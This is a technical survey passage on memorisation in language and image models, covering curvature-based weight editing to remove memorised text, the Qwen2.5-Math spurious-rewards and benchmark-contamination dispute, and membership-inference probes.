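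Most of these studies used Pythia or GPT-Neo, which were both trained on the Pile. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, and measured how far the model's output departed from the memorised text. In every family, a small set of heads was important for most kinds of text. These heads were in similar layers in models of the same family, but the layers differed between families. Finding an important head in a low layer of GPT-Neo therefore does little to show where such heads are in a model from another family.

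The model families also memorise different kinds of text. Code and other strictly formatted text made up about three-quarters of the memorised sequences in the Pythia models, compared with 40% to 49% in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Part of that gap arises because the researchers counted a mixed category in the OLMo 2 data as free text. Even so, an unfiltered sample of Pythia's memorised passages will be mostly code and templates, which models often guess rather than recall.

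Chen and colleagues found another sign that recitation depends on particular components. When they added random noise to the first layer's activations, the attention patterns partly recovered in later layers, but less so for memorised text. Stoehr and colleagues, by contrast, had found memorised paragraphs harder to disrupt than others when they changed a single word of the prompt. Both results can hold, because noise affects every token at once, including the rare ones that seem to matter most, whereas changing one random word usually misses them.

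### Pictures in image generators

Image generators can also reproduce training pictures, usually when the prompt is the caption that came with the picture. In *Finding NeMo* (2024), Hintersdorf and colleagues searched for the neurons responsible in the layers of Stable Diffusion through which the caption influences the picture. They reported that a few neurons, sometimes only one, caused the model to copy a particular training picture. When they switched those neurons off, the model produced other pictures for the same caption.

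That is a more local result than any study of text obtained for a single passage. *Finding Dori* (2025) disputes it, arguing that memorisation in these models is less local than researchers had assumed. The disagreement resembles the one over text. Switching off a neuron that links a caption to a picture may stop the caption from producing the picture but leave the picture recoverable in another way, just as GPT-Neo could still recite passages from a shifted or reworded prompt after researchers had supposedly removed them. A test that uses only the original caption therefore cannot show whether the picture has been deleted.

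## Removing memorised text by the curvature of the loss

To find the neurons behind a memorised passage, developers need to know the passage, but they don't know most of what their language models have memorised. In October 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a method that works without a list of passages to remove. It deletes the parts of a model's weights that each matter to only a few training examples. The researchers tested it on two versions of the language model OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and on an image classifier. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* also describes the work.

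### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. If the loss is at a minimum, moving the weights a distance *d* raises it by about

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × *d*²

A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

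The loss on a single memorised example tends to have high curvature, because it is low only at a precise setting of the weights. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) proposes using curvature to measure how far a network has memorised each training image, but it measures how the loss curves under small changes to the image instead of the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar measure to image generators.

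Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, so they instead looked for memorised text in directions of *low* curvature. Suppose a model has memorised one passage out of 1,000, and in one direction that passage has a curvature of 100 while the others have none. The average curvature in that direction is 100/1,000 = 0.1. In another direction, which affects a rule of grammar, all 1,000 passages have a curvature of 1, so the average is 1. The first direction is 100 times sharper for the memorised passage but ten times flatter on average. Even if the model has memorised every passage, each in its own direction, all those directions have a lower average curvature than the shared one.

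Repetition should weaken this contrast, since ten copies of the passage among the 1,000 texts would raise its average curvature to 1. The edited 7-billion-parameter model could still recite the opening of the US Constitution, which presumably appears many times in web text.

### From two averages to an edited matrix

The full curvature of a large model is too big to compute. A weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so a table with an entry for every pair of weights would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. The researchers therefore used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015. For the same matrix, K-FAC uses two tables with 116 million entries in total.

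Suppose the matrix *W* turns the input activations *a* into the output *Wa*. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a random sample of its training text. Record *a* and the gradient *g*, which measures how the loss responds to each output of the matrix. The loss uses a next token drawn from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no labels.
2. Average the products of these numbers to get two covariance matrices, *A* = average of *aaᵀ* and *G* = average of *ggᵀ*. K-FAC estimates the curvature as *G* ⊗ *A*, a large matrix made by multiplying every entry of *G* by the whole of *A*.
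3. Find the eigenvectors *uᵢ* of *G*, with eigenvalues *λᵢ*, and *vⱼ* of *A*, with eigenvalues *μⱼ*. Each pair gives one component of the weight matrix, *uᵢvⱼᵀ*, with an estimated curvature of *λᵢμⱼ*.
4. Rank the components by *λᵢμⱼ*. Keep those at the top until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If *A* has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and *G* has eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total means keeping only the component with a product of 12, so the method can delete most of a matrix's components while keeping most of the curvature.

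For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept 60% in two of the three matrices in each of three neighbouring feed-forward layers. They chose the layers and the percentage by trying many combinations on passages they knew the model had memorised. The method therefore needs some known examples of memorised text, though far fewer than the developer wants to remove. Goodfire suggests that dataset statistics might eventually replace these examples.

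K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and, as *AI Engram* (2026) notes, assumes that a layer's input activations are independent of its output gradients. Memorisation may well break this independence assumption. Suppose an input direction and an output direction are active only on the same one text in 100, each with a squared strength of 1. The true average of the product of their squared strengths is 1/100, but K-FAC multiplies their separate averages, each 1/100, and gets 1/10,000. This underestimate would push memorising directions further down the ranking, which would help this method.

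A variant called EK-FAC corrects the estimated values with one more pass over the data, according to *Under the Influence* (2026). The correction may not matter much in practice. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) retrained a small digit classifier on pictures of clothing, and used the method with and without this correction to protect what the classifier had already learned. Both versions came reasonably close to a more exact calculation.

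The ranking also leaves out how much of each component the weight matrix contains. Deleting a component of size *c* moves the weights by *c*, so the formula gives a rise in loss of ½*λᵢμⱼc*². Deleting a component with curvature 1 and size 3 would raise the loss by 4.5, and deleting one with curvature 4 and size 1 would raise it by 2, yet the method deletes the first one sooner. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public coding project, plans to compare the original ranking with one that includes *c*². So far it has no results of its own and lists the original study's figures as the results it expects.

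### Recitation before and after

The researchers tested the edit on two sets of memorised text. The first contained passages from the training data that the model could continue exactly for at least 48 tokens. They used half of these passages to choose the settings and the other half for testing. The second set, which they used only for testing, contained 512 historical quotations for which the 7-billion-parameter model could supply the last eight tokens.

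They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, described earlier, which learns which weights to delete from a list of target passages. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which uses no data. It splits a weight matrix into components and ranks them by how much each stretches its input. The table shows the share of passages that each model still recited exactly and its perplexity on other text (lower is better).

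| Method | 7B: training text | Quotations | Perplexity | 1B: training text | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| Curvature (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

All three methods nearly stopped the model from reciting training passages like the ones used to set them up, but BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit removed most of them, even though no quotations were used to set it up. The difference was just as clear when the researchers also counted near matches. By that count, 23.8% of the quotations in the larger model survived the curvature edit and 79.0% survived BalancedSubnet.

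This is good evidence that memorised passages share some structure in the weights, but weaker evidence that curvature is the best way to find it. In the larger model, SVD did about as well on both sets of text and had a slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clear advantage only on the smaller model's quotations. SVD produced some odd text, such as a garbled line from *Macbeth*, but the researchers saw only two examples.

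The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity by 20%, to about the level of the unedited model with 1 billion parameters. Removing risky passages before training, as Borkar and colleagues did, raised perplexity far less.

Damaging a model reduces recitation, whichever part is removed. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) makes this point about a method that deletes attention heads to reduce recitation, and includes a control that deletes the same number at random. In the Goodfire study, BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did and still left 60% of the quotations, so general damage of that size need not stop recitation. BalancedSubnet is only a partial control, however, because it damages a model in its own way. The edited model often repeated "measure" over and over, even after an ordinary prompt such as "The opposite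 of up is".

The researchers also tried prompts that began or ended at a different point, a test that had exposed weaknesses in earlier removal methods. These prompts raised the average number of tokens recited from 6.6 to 13.3 in the model with the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 in the one with BalancedSubnet. Both increases were smaller than those Huang and colleagues had seen for two retraining methods, though in a different model. The curvature edit seems harder to get around, but the model still retains some of the text. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed it completely, and they expect further training could bring it back. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, are similarly cautious about editing a few neurons for each known passage. In an older OLMo model, this left 24% of the passages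 recoverable.

### Wrong labels in a vision model

The image classifier gives clearer evidence because each image has a correct label that the model can return to. The researchers trained a vision transformer with random labels on 10% of its training images. They then edited its first and last feed-forward layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| | No edit | SVD | Curvature (K-FAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
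| Mislabelled images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on validation images | 67.0% | 67.8% | 71.7% |

General damage cannot explain these results, because it would not make the model better at recognising new images. The model had evidently learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels were overriding that knowledge. Curvature also did better than SVD here, although SVD suppressed the wrong labels just as well.

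The method may work less well on models trained with much less weight decay than usual. The researchers trained similar models with different amounts of weight decay and measured how strongly memorised and clean images activated each group of components. The two kinds of image became easier to separate as weight decay increased, with a large jump around 0.3, the usual setting for this kind of model.

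### From recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then gave the larger language model a range of other tasks. They report how much of its original performance it kept after the curvature edit:

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied ("open book") | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory ("closed book") | 74–86% |
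| Mathematics that involves arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The researchers interpret this as a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, shows the difference most directly because they ran it both with and without a source text. The model's score fell from 76.0 to 72.0 out of 100 with the text, and from 78.0 to 64.8 without it.

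The order of the tasks also matched how strongly each one activated the model's lowest-curvature components compared with its highest-curvature ones. Arithmetic, like memorised text, relied more on the low-curvature components, while logic problems and open-book questions relied on them less.

The model kept only 40% of its original score on a test of multi-step arithmetic and 63% on a test of counting objects. The improvement in logic was small. The largest gain was on true-or-false expressions, from 76.4% to 81.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 250.

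BalancedSubnet damaged arithmetic much less than the curvature edit did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's score fell from 67.5 to 61.0 with BalancedSubnet and to 44.7 with the curvature edit. A developer who already has the passages to remove might reasonably prefer BalancedSubnet, even though it tends to produce nonsense.

### Whether the model remembers its sums

One GSM8K problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities, which have 20, 80 and 160. The edited model worked out all three numbers correctly, in the same words as the original model, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Much of the drop in mathematics performance seems to come from arithmetic mistakes like this.

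The researchers suggest two explanations. The model may have memorised the answers to sums, or it may calculate them using precise directions that few other tasks need. Goodfire compares the first to the way people use memorised multiplication tables in mental arithmetic.

Average curvature cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose ten texts in 1,000 involve addition, and each has a curvature of 10 in a direction the model uses to add. The average is 0.1, the same as for the memorised passage in the earlier example, even though this direction implements a general rule. Low curvature shows that little of the training text depends on a direction, but not that the direction stores examples.

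Some evidence suggests that language models do calculate. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers on circles, much like the small network that learned addition modulo 113. Different groups of neurons handle remainders after division by numbers such as 2 and 5, and the same module works on days and months. A module like this in OLMo 2 could easily have low average curvature. But Llama is a different model from OLMo 2, and a model that can calculate may still have memorised some common sums.

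The tests of the edited model don't settle the question either. One used sums and differences of two-digit numbers. There are only 8,100 ways to add two such numbers, so a model could have memorised them all. A more informative test would compare sums that are common in the training text with longer ones that almost certainly never occur there. If the edit damaged both equally, memorised answers would be unlikely to explain the damage.

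The results for facts suggest that rarity matters. The model could still name a country's largest city or a band's lead singer about as well as before, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. The pattern is only approximate, because the researchers ordered these kinds of fact by a rough indicator of frequency from an earlier OLMo model. It still fits the averaging argument well, since a fact that few texts mention has very little effect on the average loss.

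The damage to arithmetic also results from how far the edit moves the weights. Ikram and colleagues used K-FAC for the opposite purpose, adding 3,000 new facts to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They restricted weight changes to low-curvature directions so that the new facts would interfere as little as possible with the model's existing abilities. Its GSM8K score was 73.5 before the change and between 74.0 and 76.5 afterwards, depending on the set of facts. Evidently, adding facts in these directions need not harm arithmetic, even though deleting everything already there can. Curvature predicts the effect of small changes to the weights, and setting a component to zero may be a large change.

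### Tests with exact curvature

In October 2026, an independent group repeated the main idea on networks small enough not to need the K-FAC approximation. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact average curvature of each layer in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, then kept only the directions with the highest curvature in one layer at a time.

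In one experiment, the researchers added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the training set. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, the network had nearly full accuracy on real images but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorised labels. The effect is therefore not an artefact of K-FAC. In the last layer, however, accuracy on real images and noise rose together as they kept more directions, so no choice of directions separated the two.

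In another experiment, the researchers gave wrong labels to 10% of the real images. The edit worked best when they measured curvature using only correctly labelled images. When they included the wrong labels and edited all the layers together, the separation broke down. This is a serious limitation for image classifiers, because people with messy datasets usually don't know which labels are wrong. It probably matters less for language models, because a random sample of web text contains few memorised passages.

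The experiments also only partly fit the explanation that each memorised example has its own sharp direction. The noise images contributed mainly to the low-curvature directions, as expected, but mislabelled images contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image, accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for a real image left accuracy on the real training images at 99.8%. The noise images evidently shared directions, so removing one memory damaged others. Bernstein and colleagues say their method cannot delete chosen examples.

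They also trained small transformers to work out a linear rule from a few examples in the prompt. The transformers first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at this as they memorised the training rules. Removing low-curvature directions from a feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance, but the same edit to the attention layer in that block only made performance worse.

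To explain when the edit should help, Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model whose inputs include *r* useful features and *d* "barcode" features. The barcodes are random numbers that say nothing about the right answer but differ for every example, so the model can use them to fit wrong labels. With *n* training examples, deleting the barcodes after training reduces the error on new data by

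reduction = (variance of the label noise) × *d* / (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

With 161 examples, 10 useful features and 50 barcodes, the fraction is 50/100, so the deletion removes error equal to half the variance of the label noise.

That calculation assumes someone can tell the barcodes from the useful features. An edit based on curvature distinguishes directions only by how much they vary in the training data. Each barcode has a variance of 1, and in this example a useful feature with a variance below about 1.6 mixes with them, so the edit would delete some of it too. When few labels were wrong, the linear model did best with every direction intact, and deleting the flattest ones helped only when more labels were wrong. The Goodfire results fit this pattern. The vision model, trained with 10% of its labels randomised, improved on new images after the edit, while the language models, whose training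 data contained no deliberately wrong answers, got worse at predicting new text.

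## Qwen2.5 and leaked mathematics benchmarks

The Goodfire researchers could not tell whether their language model had calculated its sums or remembered them. Benchmark scores raise a similar doubt whenever the test questions may have been in the training data. In 2025 this doubt led to a dispute about Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from Alibaba whose scores rose sharply after training that rewarded random or even wrong answers.

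### Rewards without information

Developers often improve a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, each attempt gets a reward *r*, and its effect on training depends on how it compares with the other attempts at the same problem:

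advantage = (*r* − average *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of four attempts are right, then the right attempts have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −1. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with worse and worse rewards and tested the resulting models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, initially scored 49.4%.

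| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something Qwen2.5-Math had learned before this training. They found that it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output itself, since it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%.

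The researchers also encouraged this habit directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered a Llama model's by 21.6 points. Code is only part of the explanation, because the Qwen model still improved on MATH-500 as much as before when they rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

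Random rewards push each token up as often as down, so they should not reinforce any particular behaviour. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit on how far GRPO moves a token's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, for example, once the probability is more than 20% above or below its starting value, rewards that would push it further away have no effect. For a token that starts at 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore cancel only downward pushes on this token, so the token tends to become more likely. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can act in both directions. On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

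### Questions that the model could finish

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that the model was retrieving leaked answers. They gave it the first part of each benchmark question and checked whether it could supply the rest word for word. For example, it reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 question from the opening "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is" and then solved it. The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly from its first 60%.

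| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (a competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in its training data, because the newer benchmarks control for what a good model could guess.

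The leak's existence does not prove that it caused the gains from random rewards. The best evidence that it did comes from comparing the model's results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong-answer rewards each raised the model's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, the changes from all rewards except the true one ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

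Wu and colleagues also generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, such as a chain of ten operations on random numbers. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought little or no improvement, and rewarding only bad answers quickly ruined performance. However, besides being new, these problems differ from MATH-500 in testing long calculations with many decimal places, and the researchers had to reward answers by how close they came to the correct value. A habit that helps with competition problems might help little here, so the weak results from random rewards are only moderate evidence against the explanation that Shao and colleagues prefer.

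The two explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues found coherent worked steps and even Python code in the model's answers to truncated questions, and they suspect that the training data included benchmark problems with full solutions. A model trained on such data could learn both the answers and the habit of writing code.

### Starting scores and stronger models

Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, substantially lowered the model's score before reinforcement learning, so much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to what it could already score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone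 claims reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with ordinary prompting.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also challenge the explanations based on clipping and contamination. They repeated the random-reward training with and without clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, the reverse of what the clipping explanation predicts. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable improvement without clipping, but also found that such runs varied a lot by chance.

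Chen and colleagues found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimate that the rewards' direct effect was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. Clipping could still matter, because the direct effects of random rewards largely cancel out over many updates, while a small but consistent effect from clipping accumulates.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. In line with this, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved more than the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They conclude that contamination cannot account for the gains. But they also state that the original Llama and the stronger model both show contamination on MATH-500, so this comparison does not rule contamination out.

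### A proposed circuit for leaked answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after such training. They first tracked perplexity on MATH-500 while the model trained on rewards for wrong answers. Its perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text. In Llama and OLMo models, perplexity rose on both. On LiveMathBench, used as the leak-free benchmark, Qwen's perplexity on the answers stayed high.

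The rise on the full text is unsurprising, because the reward does not depend on predicting the wording of a question. The fall on the answers is more informative and is consistent with retrieval. However, it could also occur if the model became better at the kind of problem in MATH-500. LiveMathBench is a weak control for that possibility because its problems are much harder for this model.

To find where the change took effect, the researchers patched activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improved accuracy appeared. Patching the feed-forward layers (MLPs) recovered more of the improvement than patching attention. The effect was high from the early layers up to layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama and OLMo, it was very low at every layer. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval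 of a memorised answer and that layers 21 onwards adapt to the signal.

Patching earlier layers worked about as well as patching layers 18 to 20, so patching alone does not identify that region, but other measurements do point to it. A linear probe distinguished the two groups of questions most accurately at layer 20. For one question whose answer was 4, the logit lens showed an early signal at layer 19 and a strong push towards "4" at layer 23. When the model got the same question wrong, the later layers still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker.

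The evidence for adaptation from layer 21 onward is less direct. The researchers replaced parts of each feed-forward layer with averaged or random weights and measured how far the output shifted. For two of the three parts, the shift peaked at layers 21 and 22. The size of the shift shows how much the output depends on those weights, but not how much training had changed them.

In a more direct test, the researchers restored the original weights in some of the trained model's feed-forward layers. The table shows accuracy on questions they classified as ones the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

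| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Accuracy on questions the model had always got right hardly changed. But these layers could not produce the gain by themselves. A model with trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 scored 46% on the MinervaMath questions, slightly below the original model, which means that much of what training changed is in other layers.

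Finally, Yan and colleagues scaled the activations of individual neurons. In each layer they chose the ten that were most active and most strongly promoted the tokens of the correct answer. At layer 18, weakening these neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Neither change had a consistent effect on LiveMathBench. The effects are small, and when the researchers tested all 28 layers, accuracy varied about as much at several others. Because the chosen neurons promote the correct answer, strengthening them might raise accuracy even if the model had not memorised the answer.

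The newer Qwen3-8B could also complete truncated benchmark questions, and its weights showed a similar peak at layer 33. But patching had little effect in any layer, much as in Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues attribute the weak effect to weaker contamination, but it could equally mean that a model can retrieve leaked answers without this circuit.

### What a change from wrong to right proves

Yan and colleagues treat questions that the model answered correctly only after training as leaked, and questions it answered correctly all along as examples of genuine reasoning. This assumes part of their conclusion, because some answers would also change from wrong to right if training had only taught the model to use a better format or write more code. They attribute the improved answers on LiveMathBench to format and existing abilities, but count the same change as retrieval on another benchmark.

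The comparison group has a similar problem. It consists of questions the model always answered correctly, which come from the same leaked benchmark, and a model is especially likely to get a question right from the start if it has memorised the answer well. These questions are probably also easier, so a probe that separates the two groups may be detecting difficulty, as may the other measurements that contrast them.

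The classification also depends heavily on how the model is tested. According to the table, the original model correctly answered 78% of the MATH-500 questions that it had supposedly got wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this to existing contamination, but a different prompt or sampling method seems a likelier reason for the mismatch with their own labels. In a smaller Qwen model, restoring layers 18 to 20 reduced the number of correct answers from 15 out of 38 to one. That is a large effect, but the trained model had already failed on the other 23 questions, which it had supposedly learned to answer.

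It is uncertain whether MinervaMath leaked. Yan and colleagues count it as contaminated, and they found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at completing the improved MinervaMath questions after training. But in the test by Wu and colleagues, the model completed only one of the benchmark's 272 questions. If MinervaMath did not leak, the circuit affects questions that the model had never seen, and so involves something other than leaked answers.

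It would be better to label the questions before training, by whether the original model can complete them. Researchers could then compare leaked and unleaked questions of similar difficulty, including those that did not improve. If the circuit retrieves leaked answers, then among the questions that improved, restoring layers 18 to 20 should reduce accuracy most on the leaked ones.

Yan and colleagues also built an audit that weakens the neurons only when a probe at layer 19 flags a question. The probe flagged 79 of 128 improved MATH-500 questions, and the intervention turned 19 right answers wrong. The probe flagged only three of the 330 questions in four newer or less familiar benchmarks. The audit could help check suspicious gains, but the probe might be responding to the style of MATH-500 problems. Testing it on new problems written in that style would show whether it detects the leak.

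### Reading membership from activations

A more general approach is to train a probe to distinguish training examples ("members") from other examples. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this on published language models in *From Representation to Readout*. For Qwen2-7B, they used WikiMIA-2024-Hard, where members are older than a cut-off date and non-members are newer. For Tulu 3, whose training data is public, they compared examples from its later training stages with held-out examples from the same two sources.

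| Data | Highest probe AUC |
|---|---|
| WikiMIA-2024-Hard | 0.78 |
| Tulu 3, WildChat | 0.605 |
| Tulu 3, Aya | 0.553 |

Such a probe can succeed without detecting membership if the two sets of text differ in topic or wording. Dai and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the text alone, using word frequencies and simple statistics, and retrained the probes with shuffled labels. They count a probe as informative only if it beats the text-only classifier and the shuffled version performs at chance. On WikiMIA, the probe clearly beat the text-only classifier.

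Even this control is incomplete when members and non-members come from different periods. The network may respond differently to texts that mention unfamiliar events, even if it has not stored any particular older text, and a word count cannot detect this. The two Tulu comparisons mostly avoid this problem, and in them the probes did only slightly better than chance. But they used another model and another stage of training, so the choice of non-members may not explain the whole difference in probe performance.

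*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty. The method changes a model's weights slightly to make one example less likely, then uses the shift in the example's activations to predict whether it was in the training data. The paper reports much better results than earlier attacks, many of which barely beat chance when members and non-members come from the same distribution. But its non-members are facts from after the model's training or questions with wrong answers, so a classifier could do well by detecting that a statement is new or false.

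Probes can also fail to detect membership when a model has certainly been trained on the data. Dai and colleagues trained a model on a known set of olympiad problems and then probed it for membership. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, no better than before the training. A loss-based attack reached 0.61 on the same model. The probe had few examples to learn from, so its failure is only weak evidence that the activations lacked the information.

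### Decodable and used information

For this reason, Dai and colleagues measured how well each layer predicts the individual tokens of an example's solution. They compare three losses on the correct next token: that of a baseline that knows only how common each token is, that of a linear probe trained on the layer's activations, and that of the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix. For each layer,

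decodable information *D* = average of (baseline loss − probe loss)

used information *U* = average of (baseline loss − logit-lens loss)

gap *G* = *D* − *U*

If the baseline has a loss of 6, the probe 3 and the logit lens 4, then *D* is 3, *U* is 2 and *G* is 1, so the layer contains information about the next token that the model's output matrix does not yet read out.

Calling *U* "used" overstates what it measures, because the logit lens can give misleading results in middle layers and does not test whether the output depends on the information.

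Training can change *D* and *U* for all examples, so the researchers subtract the change that members and non-members share:

membership effect = average change for members − average change for non-members

If *U* rises by 0.3 for members and 0.1 for non-members, the membership effect is 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 of the members' rise is a general effect of training.

When Dai and colleagues trained a model directly on the text of the members' solutions, the membership effect appeared in both *D* and *U* and grew with repeated passes. They also tested an attack that uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reconstructing possible training texts. The attack lowered *U* for all the examples, but less for members, which produced a membership effect of up to 0.20 in *U* and no comparable difference in *D*. It seems mainly to change how the model reads out what it has stored.

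### Contamination that the loss does not show

Benchmark questions can also leak into reinforcement learning. To simulate this, Dai and colleagues mixed 64 MATH-500 questions into 640 training problems for Qwen2-7B and held out another 64. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for format, but not on the written solution. They compared the resulting model with one trained directly on the solutions, with the same number of exposures.

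| | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After training on solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of an attack based on the loss | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.908 |
| Accuracy on leaked questions | 14.1% | 17.0% | |
| Accuracy on held-out questions | 13.2% | 8.8% | |

Reinforcement learning widened the gap in accuracy between leaked and held-out questions from 0.9 to 8.2 points, while the attack stayed at chance. The loss on the written solutions rose by 0.56 for the leaked questions and by almost exactly as much for the held-out ones. *D* and *U* showed almost no membership effect either.

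This is because training on a solution directly lowers the loss on that text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any solution that reaches the right answer. The model can therefore get better at answering a leaked question without making the published solution more likely. A developer who checks only the loss on published solutions would miss this kind of contamination.

The evidence for the change in accuracy is weaker than the evidence that the attack failed. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap between leaked and held-out questions runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, and the gap widened more because accuracy fell on the held-out questions than because it rose on the leaked ones. Dai and colleagues tested only attacks based on likelihood, so another kind might have detected the leak. In Qwen2.5-Math, the questions appear to have leaked earlier, as text, which is why Wu and colleagues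 could find them by asking the model to complete them.

### A direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal that separates two ways of answering. They collected questions that need reasoning, such as mathematics problems, and questions that need recall, such as the name of a capital city. For a mixed collection, GPT-4o scored how much reasoning each question needed. The direction at a given layer is

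*v* = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on recall questions

The projection of a question's activation onto *v* had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's score of 0.84 in a Llama model and 0.75 in a Mistral model. Adding *v* to the activations improved performance on reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved performance on recall questions. The researchers used validation questions to choose how much of *v* to add or subtract.

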